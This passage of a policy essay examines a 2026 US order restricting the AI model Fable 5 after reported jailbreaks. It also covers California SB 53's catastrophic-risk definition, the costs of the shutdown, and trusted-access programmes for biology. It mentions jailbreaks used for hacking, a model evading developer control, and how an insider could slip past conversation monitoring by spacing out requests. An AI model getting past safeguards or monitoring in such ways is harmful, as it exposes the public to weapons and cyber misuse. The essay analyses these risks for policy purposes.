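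The order's ban on foreigners is weak evidence of whom officials feared. It fits a fear of foreign governments or hackers better than a fear of domestic terrorism, because it would have left the model available to an American attacker such as Livelsberger. But export controls can restrict only exports, and the Commerce Department may have chosen a nationality rule because it had the power to impose one quickly.

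Biological terrorism is more likely to have been a factor. The filters on Claude Opus 4 were partly a response to fear of terrorists with basic training, but Anthropic broadened them for Fable 5 because it had become more worried about attackers with money and expertise. In August it cited an assessment by American intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain biological and chemical weapons programmes. A wealthy cult like Aum Shinrikyo would also count as a well-resourced attacker, so terrorism may have been one reason for the broader filters, though Anthropic's examples were mostly about states.

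No public evidence links the order of 12 June to biology. Officials may have had classified reasons that they left out of the letter, so nobody outside the government can be sure of the motive.

### How governments define the danger

Ten days before the order, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that let developers submit models for a government safety review before release. It also set up a clearinghouse for agencies to share information about software flaws. The review was voluntary and, according to The Decoder, apparently not yet running when the government acted against Fable 5. That left the government with only a compulsory power designed for exports. Anthropic said it wanted a law that would let the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts.

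CAISI's testing agreements with developers cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers but not the bombings and shootings that make up nearly all recorded plots involving chatbots.

California's law SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives a more exact definition. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk", but does not let the state block a release. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

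These hypothetical incidents show where the definition ends.

| What the model does | Result | Covered by SB 53's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Helps someone build an ordinary bomb | 168 deaths | No, because it is not a CBRN weapon |
| Gives expert-level help with a biological weapon | 60 deaths | Yes, unless similar information was already public |
| Helps a hacker who directs the attack | $2 billion in damage | No, because a person is in charge |
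| Carries out the same attack with no human oversight | $2 billion in damage | Yes |

An attack like the Oklahoma City bombing would fall outside the definition even if a chatbot had designed the bomb. The activity described in the Amazon report would also fall outside it, because people were directing the model.

SB 53's exception for public information matters most for the argument about uplift. The law excludes risks from information that people can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model of this kind. This makes the comparison with internet search part of the legal test. A chatbot that only repeats a chemistry textbook does not create a catastrophic risk under the law, even if its answer looks alarming.

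The exception in California's SB 53 also avoids a weakness of the marginal argument for open models, in which each release makes the next one look less dangerous. Under the law, a developer cannot excuse its model by pointing out that another company's chatbot gives the same answer. Anthropic defended Fable 5 with that comparison. It may have been a good reason to turn the model back on, since equivalent tools stayed in use while it was shut down, but the exception would not have covered it. The exception has a loophole, though, because a chatbot's answer may become public information from another source if someone posts it on a website.

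Judging what counts as a similar form will be hard. A developer could argue that every fact in a plan like those GAO obtained was public, while a prosecutor could reply that a finished plan is very different from facts scattered over 20 websites. When a chatbot diagnoses a user's own failed experiment, nothing similar is likely to be public. The legal comparison also covers only the information, not what people can do with it.

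The EU's code of practice is more directly about attackers. It treats CBRN risk as the risk that a model significantly lowers the barriers they face or significantly increases the harm they could do.

### The costs of restriction and the case for acting before proof

For 19 days, security teams could not use Fable 5 to protect their systems, and programmers lost a tool that some had already built into their work. Steptoe advised firms not to rely on a single model for anything critical. Biologists lost less on 12 June because the filters already kept them from using Fable 5 for research, but that restriction lasted much longer. Anthropic reported that its protein designers had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. Even if that figure is too high, researchers elsewhere were missing a useful tool.

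There was still a reasonable case for a short pause. Amazon had the expertise to recognise a serious problem, and British testers had already made some progress towards a universal jailbreak. If officials had waited for proof of harm, the proof might have been a successful attack. Anthropic had used the same precautionary argument to justify its own filters, so it had little basis for objecting in principle.

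The argument for a shutdown weakens as testing makes it less likely that the reported jailbreak is serious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a serious jailbreak would cause $200 million of damage a day. If there is a one-in-20 chance that the reported jailbreak is serious, a shutdown prevents $10 million of damage a day on average. If testing lowers that chance to one in 1,000, the shutdown prevents only $200,000 a day, but users lose as much as before. A shutdown is therefore easiest to defend when it is short and ends automatically unless testing finds something serious.

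The government also chose a blunt remedy. Anthropic eventually fixed the problem by tightening its filters. An order to block the reported behaviour by a deadline would have addressed the danger more directly than a rule based on nationality, and might have let most customers keep the model.

In September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and let everyone use it to find software flaws, though not to write code that exploits them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the cybersecurity filters now interrupt programmers about 60% less often. So less than three months after the controls ended, Anthropic was permitting most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that finding flaws with Fable 5 had been an emergency. It does not prove that the order was wrong, because a few months gave defenders time to prepare and rivals time to catch up.

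### Fable 5.2 and trusted access in December 2026

The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, appeared on 9 November and are again the same model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing useful work in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Biologists can apply to have the biology filters relaxed through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. The other filters, including those against hacking, stay in place. The programme enrolled its first participants around September, about three months after Fable 5 launched. At that time, Mythos 5.1 was open only to American organisations, and Anthropic was negotiating with the government to admit foreign ones.

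Anthropic still judges that the model falls short of CB-2, its higher biological threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of an exercise in which teams spent up to 16 hours on a research problem. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and saving time is of limited use if the resulting plan would not work. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but doubts that this kind of test would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

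Trusted access should stop most of the people the first biological filters were meant to stop, because an angry amateur has no laboratory to vouch for him. It offers less protection against insiders. The government scientist who was probably responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters would have passed almost any check of his employer and qualifications. Anthropic relies on monitoring to catch such people, and it keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days by default, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. That is long enough to investigate a suspicious request soon after it appears, but an attacker who spread his questions over a year would be much harder to recognise unless the monitoring system had flagged the early ones in time.
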